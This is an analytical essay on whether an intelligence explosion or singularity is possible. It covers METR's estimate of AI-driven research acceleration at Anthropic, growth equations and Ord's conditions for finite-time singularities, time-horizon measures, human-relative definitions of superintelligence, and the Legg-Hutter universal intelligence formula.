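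METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives more direct evidence about AI's own contribution. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, examined internal data and interviewed staff. Its main conclusions, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, are that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index the figure is 1.9 times, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason.

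Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

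Earlier in the year, Anthropic had estimated that AI would need to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it then did to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was very sceptical, and argued that making research labour 40 times faster would do much more than double progress. METR's result suggests that Anthropic overestimated how much help was needed, unless AI's help to staff had grown tenfold within months.

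Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of progress from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about computing bottlenecks. Such a doubling seems incompatible with an elasticity of zero, at which extra labour would have no effect. But Davidson adds that a bottleneck could still appear later, and has always considered this the most plausible version of the bottleneck claim. In the simple case with an elasticity of 0.5, progress also almost doubled but could go no further. A twofold speed-up could therefore be the start of a much larger one or close to the maximum.

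METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and the computing power needed for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its understanding changed several times during the assessment. Outsiders can't properly check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

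Even perfect access to the data wouldn't reveal a distant ceiling. If the growth rate falls in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling already reached, a ceiling at 1,000 times the present level would reduce today's growth rate by 0.1%, and one at a million times would reduce it by 0.0001%. METR's estimate of the current speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, which is far too imprecise to show either reduction.

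## Could intelligence grow to infinity in a finite time?

If there were no ceiling, a system's capacity could grow without limit, but this might take forever. A mathematical singularity also requires capacity to pass every finite level before some particular date.

The simplest example is about computing speed. Suppose computers double in speed every two years while people do the research, and then AI systems running on those computers take over. Their first doubling also takes two years, but they then work twice as fast, so the next takes only one year. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on. The times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so the speed passes every finite level before the four years are over.

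Ord credits this example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, whose own model was a little more complicated. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that this rate rises in proportion to the number of computer scientists, both human and machine. A fixed yearly budget goes to adding machines. If one year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as many artificial researchers as there are human ones, the number of artificial researchers becomes infinite after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5, so cutting the budget by 99% delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

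Solomonoff didn't expect an infinite result. He wrote that infinities like this one usually mean the equations are no longer valid. The most he thought very likely was that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In the simpler example, the fortieth doubling would have to take about a tenth of a millisecond, which is too short to design, make and install new chips.

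In these examples, speed or the number of researchers becomes infinite. Hutter distinguishes a speed singularity from an intelligence singularity because a program that does the same calculations faster isn't necessarily more intelligent.

### The growth equation

Economists often model this kind of feedback with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here A is capacity, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how much capacity helps with further growth. When capacity doubles, the growth rate stays the same if r = 0, doubles if r = 1, and quadruples if r = 2. If r is negative, each gain slows the next one.

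The table shows how long growth takes if k = 1 and capacity starts at 1.

| r | Type of growth | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 999 | 999,999 | Never |
| 0.5 | Quadratic | 61 | 1,998 | Never |
| 1 | Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | Never |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

The case r = 2 is easy to solve. If dA/dt = A², then 1/A falls at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time. It starts at 1, so 1/A = 1 − t, and

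A = 1/(1 − t).

Capacity is 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. It has no finite value at t = 1. The formula gives −1 at t = 2, which is meaningless, so the equation cannot be used to predict what happens after the singularity.

Human population once grew roughly like this. Ord describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years, the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Doubling the population therefore quadrupled the number of people added each year, which corresponds to r = 2. This is why von Foerster's curve, which reached infinity in 2026, fit past growth fairly well.

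For AI research, economists often let A stand for computational efficiency, meaning how much research a system can do with a given amount of computing power. They then work out r from two effects. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling A also makes ideas harder to find, so the same researchers' percentage rate of progress falls by a factor of 2^β. If the computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and

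r = 1 + λ − β.

A singularity then requires λ to be greater than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and the solution reaches infinity in a finite time. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and the solution stays finite at all times.

Ord points out that this is a model of an efficiency explosion, which produces ever more researchers of the same ability. Real systems could also use the research to become smarter.

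The equation can be useful even if it fails before A reaches infinity. If A = 1/(1 − t) held until t = 0.999 and then failed, it would still describe a thousandfold increase better than an exponential could.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with a fixed exponent, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is only because the equation allows nothing between r = 1 and slightly more than 1. There are other equations in that gap, such as

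dA/dt = A log A.

If capacity A starts at 2 and grows at a rate of A log A, it is about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 5 × 10^44 after five. An exponential with k = 1 would reach only about 300 after five units. But A log A growth never produces a singularity, because capacity is finite at every moment.

The difference is how quickly the doubling times shrink. With dA/dt = A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite time. With dA/dt = A log A, the first doublings from 2 take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time, and the nth takes roughly 1/n. These times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite.

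There is a general test for any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A). Each small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

∫ dA/f(A),

added up from the starting level to infinity. There is a singularity if this total is finite and growth never stops along the way. The boundary is very fine. Starting from 2, A log A takes forever, but A(log A)² reaches infinity after 1.44 units of time.

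Growth of the form A log A could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, for example because they learn a little from each other. Ray Kurzweil, whose books popularised the technological singularity, preferred this form for the same reason, and because it avoids infinity. He found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. But it is a narrow case, because growth could easily become slower than exponential if, for example, ideas also got harder to find.

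We therefore can't recognise an approaching singularity from rising growth rates alone. Suppose capacity grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, capacity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. It increases more than a thousandfold in the first year and about three trillionfold in two years, but it never becomes infinite. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation, because what happens later can always reverse the result.

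### When improvement comes in steps

These equations assume that every tiny gain starts helping immediately. In practice, a system has to finish building its successor before the successor can do any research. If each successor takes one unit of time to build, the smooth equation dA/dt = A² becomes a step-by-step rule: a system with capacity A builds a successor with capacity A + A². Starting from 1, the first five successors have capacities of 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The smooth equation reaches infinity after one unit of time, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

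Even much faster growth per step wouldn't produce a singularity if the generation time were constant, because there are only finitely many steps before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time falls but never goes below some minimum, even a microsecond.

Ord proves exactly when a singularity is possible. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let the gains be the amounts by which each step raises capacity. Capacity reaches infinity in a finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

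- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time.
- The gains add up to infinity.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many steps finish before any given date, so capacity is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, capacity never exceeds its starting level plus that total. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, all the steps finish by a definite date, and capacity passes every finite level before then.

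Solomonoff's doublings meet both conditions because each generation takes half as long as the one before. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a much slower speedup is enough. Suppose the first generation takes two years. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit, and a million generations take about 29 years.

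A singularity can occur even if every generation gains the same amount. If successive generations take ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on of a unit of time, and each adds 1 to capacity, capacity becomes infinite after one unit of time. The gains can also shrink, as long as their total has no limit.

A process without a singularity can grow far more explosively in practice than one with a singularity. Ord compares two processes. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capacity by 2^A, where A is the current capacity. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to capacity. Starting from 1, the first process reaches a number with 620 digits after about two units of time, but it has no singularity because its steps shorten slightly too slowly. The second reaches a singularity after about 100 units of time, but its capacity is only about 70 after 50 units.

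Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose a new system appears every year, and the successive systems are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as capable as their predecessors. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and then 1.5, as it does in Solomonoff's series. But here it halves once a year, while in Solomonoff's series it halves after every doubling. The yearly series can therefore go on forever without reaching infinity.

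### The phases that Ord expects

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall all the way to zero. Some loops are already very short. For instance, a system could redesign the software that directs its own work within seconds. But that changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Ord considers the following sequence quite plausible instead:

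1. People do all the research, and capacity grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time approaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. Capacity approaches one of the ceilings described earlier and levels off.

For example, suppose each generation doubles capacity, and the generation time falls from a year to a minimum of one month. Capacity doubles every year at first and grows 4,096-fold every year in the third phase. This depends on each generation raising capacity by a constant percentage. If each one added a constant amount, growth in the third phase would be linear.

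Economic growth may have switched from one exponential to a faster one before. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it began, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson suggests that superhuman machines could shorten the doubling time to a month or a week. However, Kremer fitted a single accelerating curve to much of the same history. The long-run data don't clearly show whether growth accelerates smoothly or in a few large jumps.

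METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. This could be the start of Ord's second phase, or the speed-up could already be near its maximum. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training, which would help show which is happening.

Growth could be dangerous even if it were no faster than exponential. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade's worth of progress would happen every year.

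### A singularity can come from the scale

A measurement can go to infinity even when nothing remarkable happens to the system. Hutter gives the example of a chess program whose skill, I, rises steadily from 0 to a perfect 1, with I = t at time t. If we instead measure its skill as 1/(1 − I), we get 1/(1 − t), the same curve that came from dA/dt = A².

On the new scale, a skill of 0.9 becomes 10 and a skill of 0.999 becomes 1,000. Going from 0.999 to 1, which is perfect play, becomes an infinite gain. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because adding 0.001 to a program's skill makes it only a tiny bit more intelligent.

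Ord gives a more practical example. Engineers often measure a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose a system does one task an hour, and its reliability rises from 90% to 100% by one percentage point a month. On average it fails every 10 hours at first, every 20 hours after five months and every 100 hours after nine. After ten months the time between failures becomes infinite, because the system has gone from one mistake in a hundred tasks to none.

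Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way we describe something. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole that contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. It took physicists decades to establish that this infinity disappears in other coordinates. The one at the black hole's centre doesn't, so physicists call it an *essential singularity*. (This isn't the technical meaning the phrase may have had in Ulam's conversation with von Neumann.)

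Many changes of scale don't remove a singularity. For example, the logarithm of A still goes to infinity when A does, although much more slowly. If A = 1/(1 − t), its natural logarithm is only 6.9 at t = 0.999 and 13.8 at t = 0.999999, but it passes every finite level before t = 1. The square root and cube of A also go to infinity when A does. Ord calls two measures *similar* if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. Two similar measures either reach infinity at the same time or never reach it.

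Whether growth is exponential can depend entirely on which of several similar measures we use. A chess player's Elo rating is based on the logarithm of a more fundamental measure of strength, so a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in that measure.

A singularity in one measure of intelligence can disappear in another if the two measures aren't similar. For example, if skill I has a maximum of 1, it is not similar to 1/(1 − I), which has no maximum. We can make any quantity with a maximum look infinite by stretching its scale near the top, and make infinite growth look finite by squeezing its scale. We can't tell from the equations which scale is right.

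Physicists can tell whether an infinity in a black hole is real or comes from their choice of coordinates, because the curvature of space and time doesn't depend on the coordinates. In Schwarzschild's solution, the curvature is finite at the event horizon and infinite at the centre. Nobody has a measure of intelligence that is independent of the choice of scale in this way. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) suggests that we may have to wait for a theory that defines a scale for intelligence, as thermodynamics did for temperature.

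Lewis illustrates the difficulty using chess engines that would never lose to a person, even in millions of games. Their odds of beating a person are effectively infinite, but we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. Although they find superhuman moves, they avoid losing mainly by not making clear mistakes.

An essential singularity in one ability could also leave other abilities finite. For example, a system's computational efficiency could become infinite while its performance levelled off on tasks whose answers a program can't check. The date of the singularity would then just be when one kind of problem was solved.

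### An infinite time horizon

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, could go to infinity in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with 50% success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers plot a model's success rate against how long each task takes a human expert, fit a curve, and find where it crosses 50%. The model itself usually finishes the tasks much faster than people do.

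In a simplified case, a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. If the chance is 10%, its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is about 6.6 hours. At 1% the horizon is 69 hours, and at 0.1% it is 693 hours. If the model stops making fatal mistakes, its horizon becomes infinite.

Ord interprets an infinite horizon as perfect reliability, for any length of time, on the kinds of task in the test. The usual definition requires only that the success rate never fall to 50%, so a model that succeeded 60% of the time on tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon.

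A system with an infinite horizon, meaning it can complete tasks of any length, could still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples. Other systems could be much better even at the skills tested, solving harder problems with less computing power. Ord also doubts that a rising horizon would drive a singularity by itself, because a singularity requires ever shorter generation times and the horizon measures only task length.

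The horizon also depends heavily on the type of task. METR (2026), a note by one of the measure's main authors, reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Naam argues from newer data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Naam also says that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than in those forecasts.

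So far the measurements don't look like a curve heading for infinity. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence. The update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

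Even the exponential shape could come from how the horizon is scaled. Lewis argues that the horizon is roughly 10^(ks), where s is a model's total score on METR's tasks and k is a constant, so a steady rise in the score appears as exponential growth in the horizon. If we took the horizon as the measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

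The required success rate can change the result from infinity to zero. If 2% of the tasks in a test were broken, a perfect system would score 98% on tasks of every length. Its 50% horizon would be infinite, but its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

METR's note accepts that there is a good argument that a system with general human-level intelligence would have an infinite horizon, so horizons would eventually have to grow faster than exponentially. There is little data on how this would happen, and forecasts are very sensitive to it. In one model, changing a single assumption about the difficulty of each new doubling of the horizon moves the forecast for a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

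If that argument is right, the horizon would become infinite at about the human level. The horizon measures difficulty by how long people take, so a system that could do anything people can do, for as long as they could do it, would get the highest possible score, and so would a system a million times more capable.

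## Is the singularity defined only by comparison with humans?

METR's time horizon has a human yardstick built into it, and so do most definitions of the singularity. One objection to these definitions goes as follows:

1. A prediction horizon is a limit on what some observer can foresee.
2. In the usual definitions, the observer is a human.
3. For a different observer, the horizon would be somewhere else, or there would be none.
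4. So "singularity" in this sense describes how a system relates to us, and not an event in the system's own history.

The horizon at sea is about five kilometres away for someone whose eyes are two metres above the water, and about 36 kilometres away for someone a hundred metres up a cliff. When a ship disappears from the first person's view, nothing happens on board, and the person on the cliff can still see it.

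Vinge accepted part of this. Hanson (1998) gathered comments on the idea from thirteen people in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and an open email debate followed. In that debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the singularity "more properly as a horizon". He still preferred "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and because he thought "horizon" wrongly suggested that the same person would arrive on the other side. An embryo becomes a child, but we don't usually say that the embryo has widened its horizons. These are reasons to think the change would be very large, but they don't make it independent of the observer.

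Science 2.0's *Singularity* compares a prediction horizon to a black hole's event horizon, and a mathematical singularity to the infinity at the black hole's centre. *The event horizon is near* adds that an event horizon looks like a singularity only to an observer who stays outside.

The objection also depends on nothing else changing when a system crosses our horizon. Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. The number is a human convention, but boiling is a real change in the water. Similarly, if systems began to improve themselves unaided at about the human level, a definition that mentioned humans would mark a real change in the systems.

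### Where people enter the definitions

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses "any man however clever". Such a machine can build a better machine than itself because it is better at designing machines than the people who built it. This argument requires only that the machine surpass its designers, whether or not they are human. If dolphins had built a machine that outdid every dolphin at designing machines, the same reasoning would apply from the dolphin level upwards.

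Vinge describes the change relative to a human observer. He writes that "from the human point of view" it will throw away all the previous rules, and that "our old models" will have to go. Yudkowsky states the strong form of Vinge's view more generally, as the claim that nobody can foresee the choices of a mind smarter than their own. This applies to any observer, so a child, a chimpanzee and a physicist would each have a different horizon beyond which they couldn't predict. To speak of *the* singularity, we have to specify whose horizon we mean.

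The futurist Ray Kurzweil measures intelligence relative to humans. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecasts that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. He bases the forecast on an exponential trend, which never becomes infinite, and nothing special happens at a billion. If intelligence doubled at a steady rate from the human level in 2029 to a billion times that in 2045, it would reach a million times the human level in late 2039, which would be an equally good date for the singularity.

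*The Singularity is Nonsense* quotes Bostrom's list of three meanings of "singularity": extremely fast technological development, superhuman AI, and a point beyond which we can predict almost nothing. The last two refer to people, but "extremely fast" also needs a comparison. If a century of progress happened in a year, people would struggle to keep up, but a mind that thought a million times faster would experience that year as a million years and might find progress very slow.

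The most careful definitions come from the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels:

- *AI* is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers fixes the baseline at current human standards and counts people with brain implants as artificial, so that the threshold for AI+ doesn't rise whenever people enhance themselves. This keeps the definition stable but ties it to the people alive when Chalmers wrote it. People with good enough implants might be more intelligent than an AI+.

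Chalmers's later reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*, defines a singularity as a rapid increase to "intelligence of far greater than human levels", as each generation of systems creates more intelligent ones. This definition refers to humans only to describe the level of intelligence reached, not the process of reaching it.

### What remains without people

Whether a mathematical singularity occurs depends on the clock used to measure time, but that clock doesn't have to belong to a person. In the earlier example of computers that keep doubling their own speed, each doubling takes two years of the computers' own thinking time, so their speed reaches infinity after four years on an outside clock but never on their own.

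An intelligence explosion doesn't need people either, except as a possible starting point. Chalmers shows this by replacing intelligence with any ability G that we can compare between systems, such as programming. For each system, G′ is the highest level of G that it could build into another system. G is *self-amplifying* relative to a starting system if two conditions hold:

- The starting system can build one that is better at G than itself, so its G′ is greater than its G.
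- Among the systems that descend from it, any increase in G brings at least a proportional increase in G′.

Suppose the starting system can build one that is 10% better. The new system can then build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on, so 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. In Chalmers's proof the starting system is "us", but the definition works equally well if the starting system is already a million times more capable than we are.

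Humans become relevant again when we ask why the explosion matters. Chalmers notes that we care about abilities such as doing science, waging war and being happy, and a rise in programming ability may not improve these. A machine that became a thousand times better only at rewriting its own code would have had an explosion, but people might not notice it.

### Does the threshold lie at the human level?

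The point at which a system can improve itself unaided would depend on the system's own abilities, not on a comparison with humans. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) gives one absolute prerequisite for an explosion: the AI must be smart enough to understand its own design. On this account, the explosion starts when a well-qualified AI "turns up for work" at an AI research laboratory. An AI that could run a household but couldn't do research wouldn't start one, though many people would call it human-level.

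The blogger Elias proposes a different threshold, the point at which technology no longer needs people to keep developing. If everyone disappeared today, datacentres would rust and factories would stop. Elias's threshold is harder to reach than Loosemore's, because an AI that did all the research might still need people to repair the power stations.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction allows a definition that doesn't mention human intelligence. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to 0.6 further improvements that the machine finds alone and 0.5 that people find with its help. The total of 1.1 is enough for an explosion, but without people it would be 0.6 and progress would die out. The machine crosses the threshold when each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement that it finds alone.

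AI might take over AI research near the human level simply because humans are the current designers. The research uses methods, tools and papers that people could invent and understand, so a system that takes over the work has to be roughly as good at it as we are. If much cleverer beings had designed the first AI using methods we couldn't follow, a machine might have to be much cleverer than us to take over from them.

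Even with human designers, the threshold for self-improvement could be below the human level. Chalmers points out that a system far less intelligent than people overall might still be able to improve itself, and could later surpass us. Today's models are uneven enough to make this plausible, since one that speeds up AI research may still be bad at everyday tasks such as making coffee.

The threshold could also be higher than the level of one person, because building a leading AI model takes large teams and a whole chip industry. An AI with the ability of one good engineer would replace only one engineer, unless it could run thousands of copies of itself.

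There is a better reason to expect a rough match. Practical Ethics' *A Second Human Singularity?* reports several researchers' claim that human brains have stayed biologically the same for the past 60,000 to 70,000 years, and that later gains came mainly from other factors, such as teaching and learning. If they are right, culture went from stone tools to computers before our brains had time to change much. We may therefore be close to the lowest level of intelligence that can produce computers, because if less intelligence were enough, computers would probably have appeared earlier. But a machine that starts with finished AI software and a library of research, rather than from nothing, might need less intelligence.

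### What is wrong with "human level"?

Computers first beat a chess novice in the 1950s and officially beat the best human player in 1997, so chess programs were within the human range for more than forty years. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, notes that there was no exact day when they reached "human-level chess". The page mostly avoids the term "human-level" because it could reasonably mean several things.

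The problem is worse for general systems, which are good at some tasks and bad at others. Suppose a system overtakes people at one more of ten abilities each year. It will take ten years to meet a definition like Good's, which requires it to surpass us at everything, and by then it will have been ahead at the first ability for nine years. The date it meets the definition depends entirely on the last ability at which it overtakes us, even if that ability has nothing to do with building better machines.

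The choice of humans also matters. Chalmers compares AI with the average person and AI+ with the most intelligent one, but a large organisation is more capable than either. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan said he had heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. He suggested that companies had already produced superhuman accomplishments, and that in this sense the singularity had already happened.

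Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses chess to challenge the idea, which people often hold, that the human range is a thin slice of a very long scale. The scale Vinding describes gives Einstein 100 points, an average person 98, a "village idiot" 90, chimpanzees 60 and rats 30, while future AI might score many hundreds of points more than Einstein. In chess, a beginner has an Elo rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and estimates put the best possible machine at only about 3,600. Most of the chess scale therefore lies between the human beginner and the human champion.

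Chess is a weak guide to the general case, as Vinding partly admits. It has a perfect strategy, which limits how far any player can surpass us. Carlsen also has many more years of practice than the beginner, so the gap between them isn't purely one of natural ability. And calling the human range narrow or wide means little without a reason to prefer one scale to another, because we can stretch or squeeze a scale.

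Many scales of AI progress stop at what people can do. OpenAI has internally used a scale with five levels: conversation, reasoning, agents, innovation and organisations. At the top level, an AI can do the work of an organisation, so a system that did the work of one company would be at the same level as one that did the work of a million companies.

Other scales go further but keep humans as the unit. Loosemore admits that no precise, objective measure of general intelligence extends much beyond the human range, but writes 1H for the human level and 1,000H for a system a thousand times more capable. If the gain were entirely in speed, a 1,000H system could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. This makes rough sense because we can compare how long the machine and a person take to do the same work. The meaning of 1,000H is much less clear for a machine that could do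 things no number of people could do.

A scale could also use the differences between people as its unit, but some of its levels may be impossible to reach. Carlsen is about 2,100 points above a chess novice rated 800. A program that far above Carlsen would need a rating of almost 5,000, far beyond the estimated limit. AI++ may also be impossible in chess, since it would have to be as far above Carlsen as he is above a mouse.

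### Would chimpanzees call us a singularity?

If chimpanzees could discuss their history, they could reasonably call the arrival of humans a singularity. Nothing in their experience could have led them to expect zoos, vaccines or logging companies, and humans now largely decide whether wild chimpanzees survive. Vinge applies the same comparison to machines, which he thinks would not be our tools any more than we are tools of chimpanzees.

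Still, they wouldn't find everything about humans unpredictable. In the 1998 debate, the programmer Hal Finney used insects to make this point. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people, and this often saves them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive around us without understanding human thought. A chimpanzee that expected humans to behave like large, dangerous animals would also be right in some of the ways that mattered most to it.

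The chimpanzees would also disagree about when the singularity happened. Those in a remote forest might date it to the first chainsaws, and others to centuries earlier, when farmers cleared their valley. Neither date was a turning point for humans, who already had a long history by then.

But humans themselves had changed. Vinding identifies two entirely new abilities, symbolic language and technology that each generation builds on. These developed gradually within our species, long after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Vinding quotes Ramez Naam's view that if human history ever had a singularity, it came when people evolved complex symbolic reasoning. This would have been just as important to humans if chimpanzees had never existed. So the chimpanzees could be right that a singularity had happened, but they would probably date it to their first encounter with us and be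 wrong by tens of thousands of years.

Vinding thinks these steps can't happen again and that AI therefore won't be to us what we are to chimpanzees. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* leaves open whether a similar divide lies above us. Chimpanzees couldn't have described language before it existed, so we shouldn't be too confident that our own minds aren't missing something comparable.

### Is it a mistake to compare machines with humans?

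A prediction horizon can depend on who is predicting and still be a matter of fact. Toxicity is similar. An amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can kill a dog, so whether it is poisonous depends on the animal. Vets can still measure how toxic chocolate is to dogs, and dog owners need to know. Likewise, we could ask experts to forecast what a system will do and score their answers. An alien might get a different score, but that wouldn't make the experts' score a matter of opinion.

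Humans are also the right reference point for risks to humans. If Anyone Builds It defines superintelligence as AI that no person or real group of people can compete with in any practically important domain. The page states that this assumes a human reference point, which the definition needs because it is about competition between humans and AI. The definition also doesn't require measuring how far a machine exceeds us. The page adds that an AI may not need to be superintelligent to cause human extinction, so even this threshold could be too high to serve as a warning.

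Once people have little chance of beating a machine, further improvement affects its results against them much less than its results against other machines. A chess player rated 700 points below a program can expect about 2% of the available points. If the program gains another 700, the player's expected share falls to about 0.03%, which makes little practical difference. But the improved program could expect about 98% of the points against its old version, the same share the old version could expect against the player.

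Chalmers asks how good a world after an intelligence explosion would be for oneself and the people one cares about, and separately how good it would be from a neutral standpoint. Replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad for us, but Chalmers thinks there is a case that it would be good from a neutral standpoint, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. A definition of the singularity that compares machines with humans suits the first question. From a neutral standpoint, there is no obvious reason to draw the line at human level rather than at chimpanzee level or far above both.

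## Can intelligence far above ours be measured without humans?

To compare two systems far smarter than people, we need a scale that extends beyond human ability. It can't depend on people to set the questions or mark the answers, which they may be unable to do at that level. Alexander's ordinals meet both conditions but measure only one kind of mathematical knowledge. The other candidates are a formula that covers every possible task, contests between machines, combined scores on many tests, and how well a system predicts text.

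### A score over all possible tasks

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected 70-odd expert definitions of intelligence. According to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, no two quite agreed. Legg and Hutter settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula:

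Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has seen and done.
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning every world that a computer program could simulate. Each one gives the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards add up to at most 1.
- μ is one of these environments, such as a coin-guessing game or chess against a certain opponent.
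- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, so their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that expects rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 in them scores 0.1 + 0.0156 + 0.0001, or about 0.116. If it became perfect in the third environment, its score would rise by less than 0.001.

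The formula doesn't mention people. A person would have a score like any other agent, but nothing in the formula changes at that level.

Universal intelligence scores have an upper limit because the weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. A score therefore can't become infinite unless we stretch the scale near the top. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Because it uses the same weights as the formula, no agent can score higher.

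Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. An estimate from a sample of environments might also miss the difference between two very capable systems. An environment whose shortest program takes 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, has a weight of about 10^−301. Mastering it would add almost nothing to a system's score, so an improvement raises the score noticeably only if it also helps in simple environments or in an enormous number of complex ones.

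### The choice of reference machine

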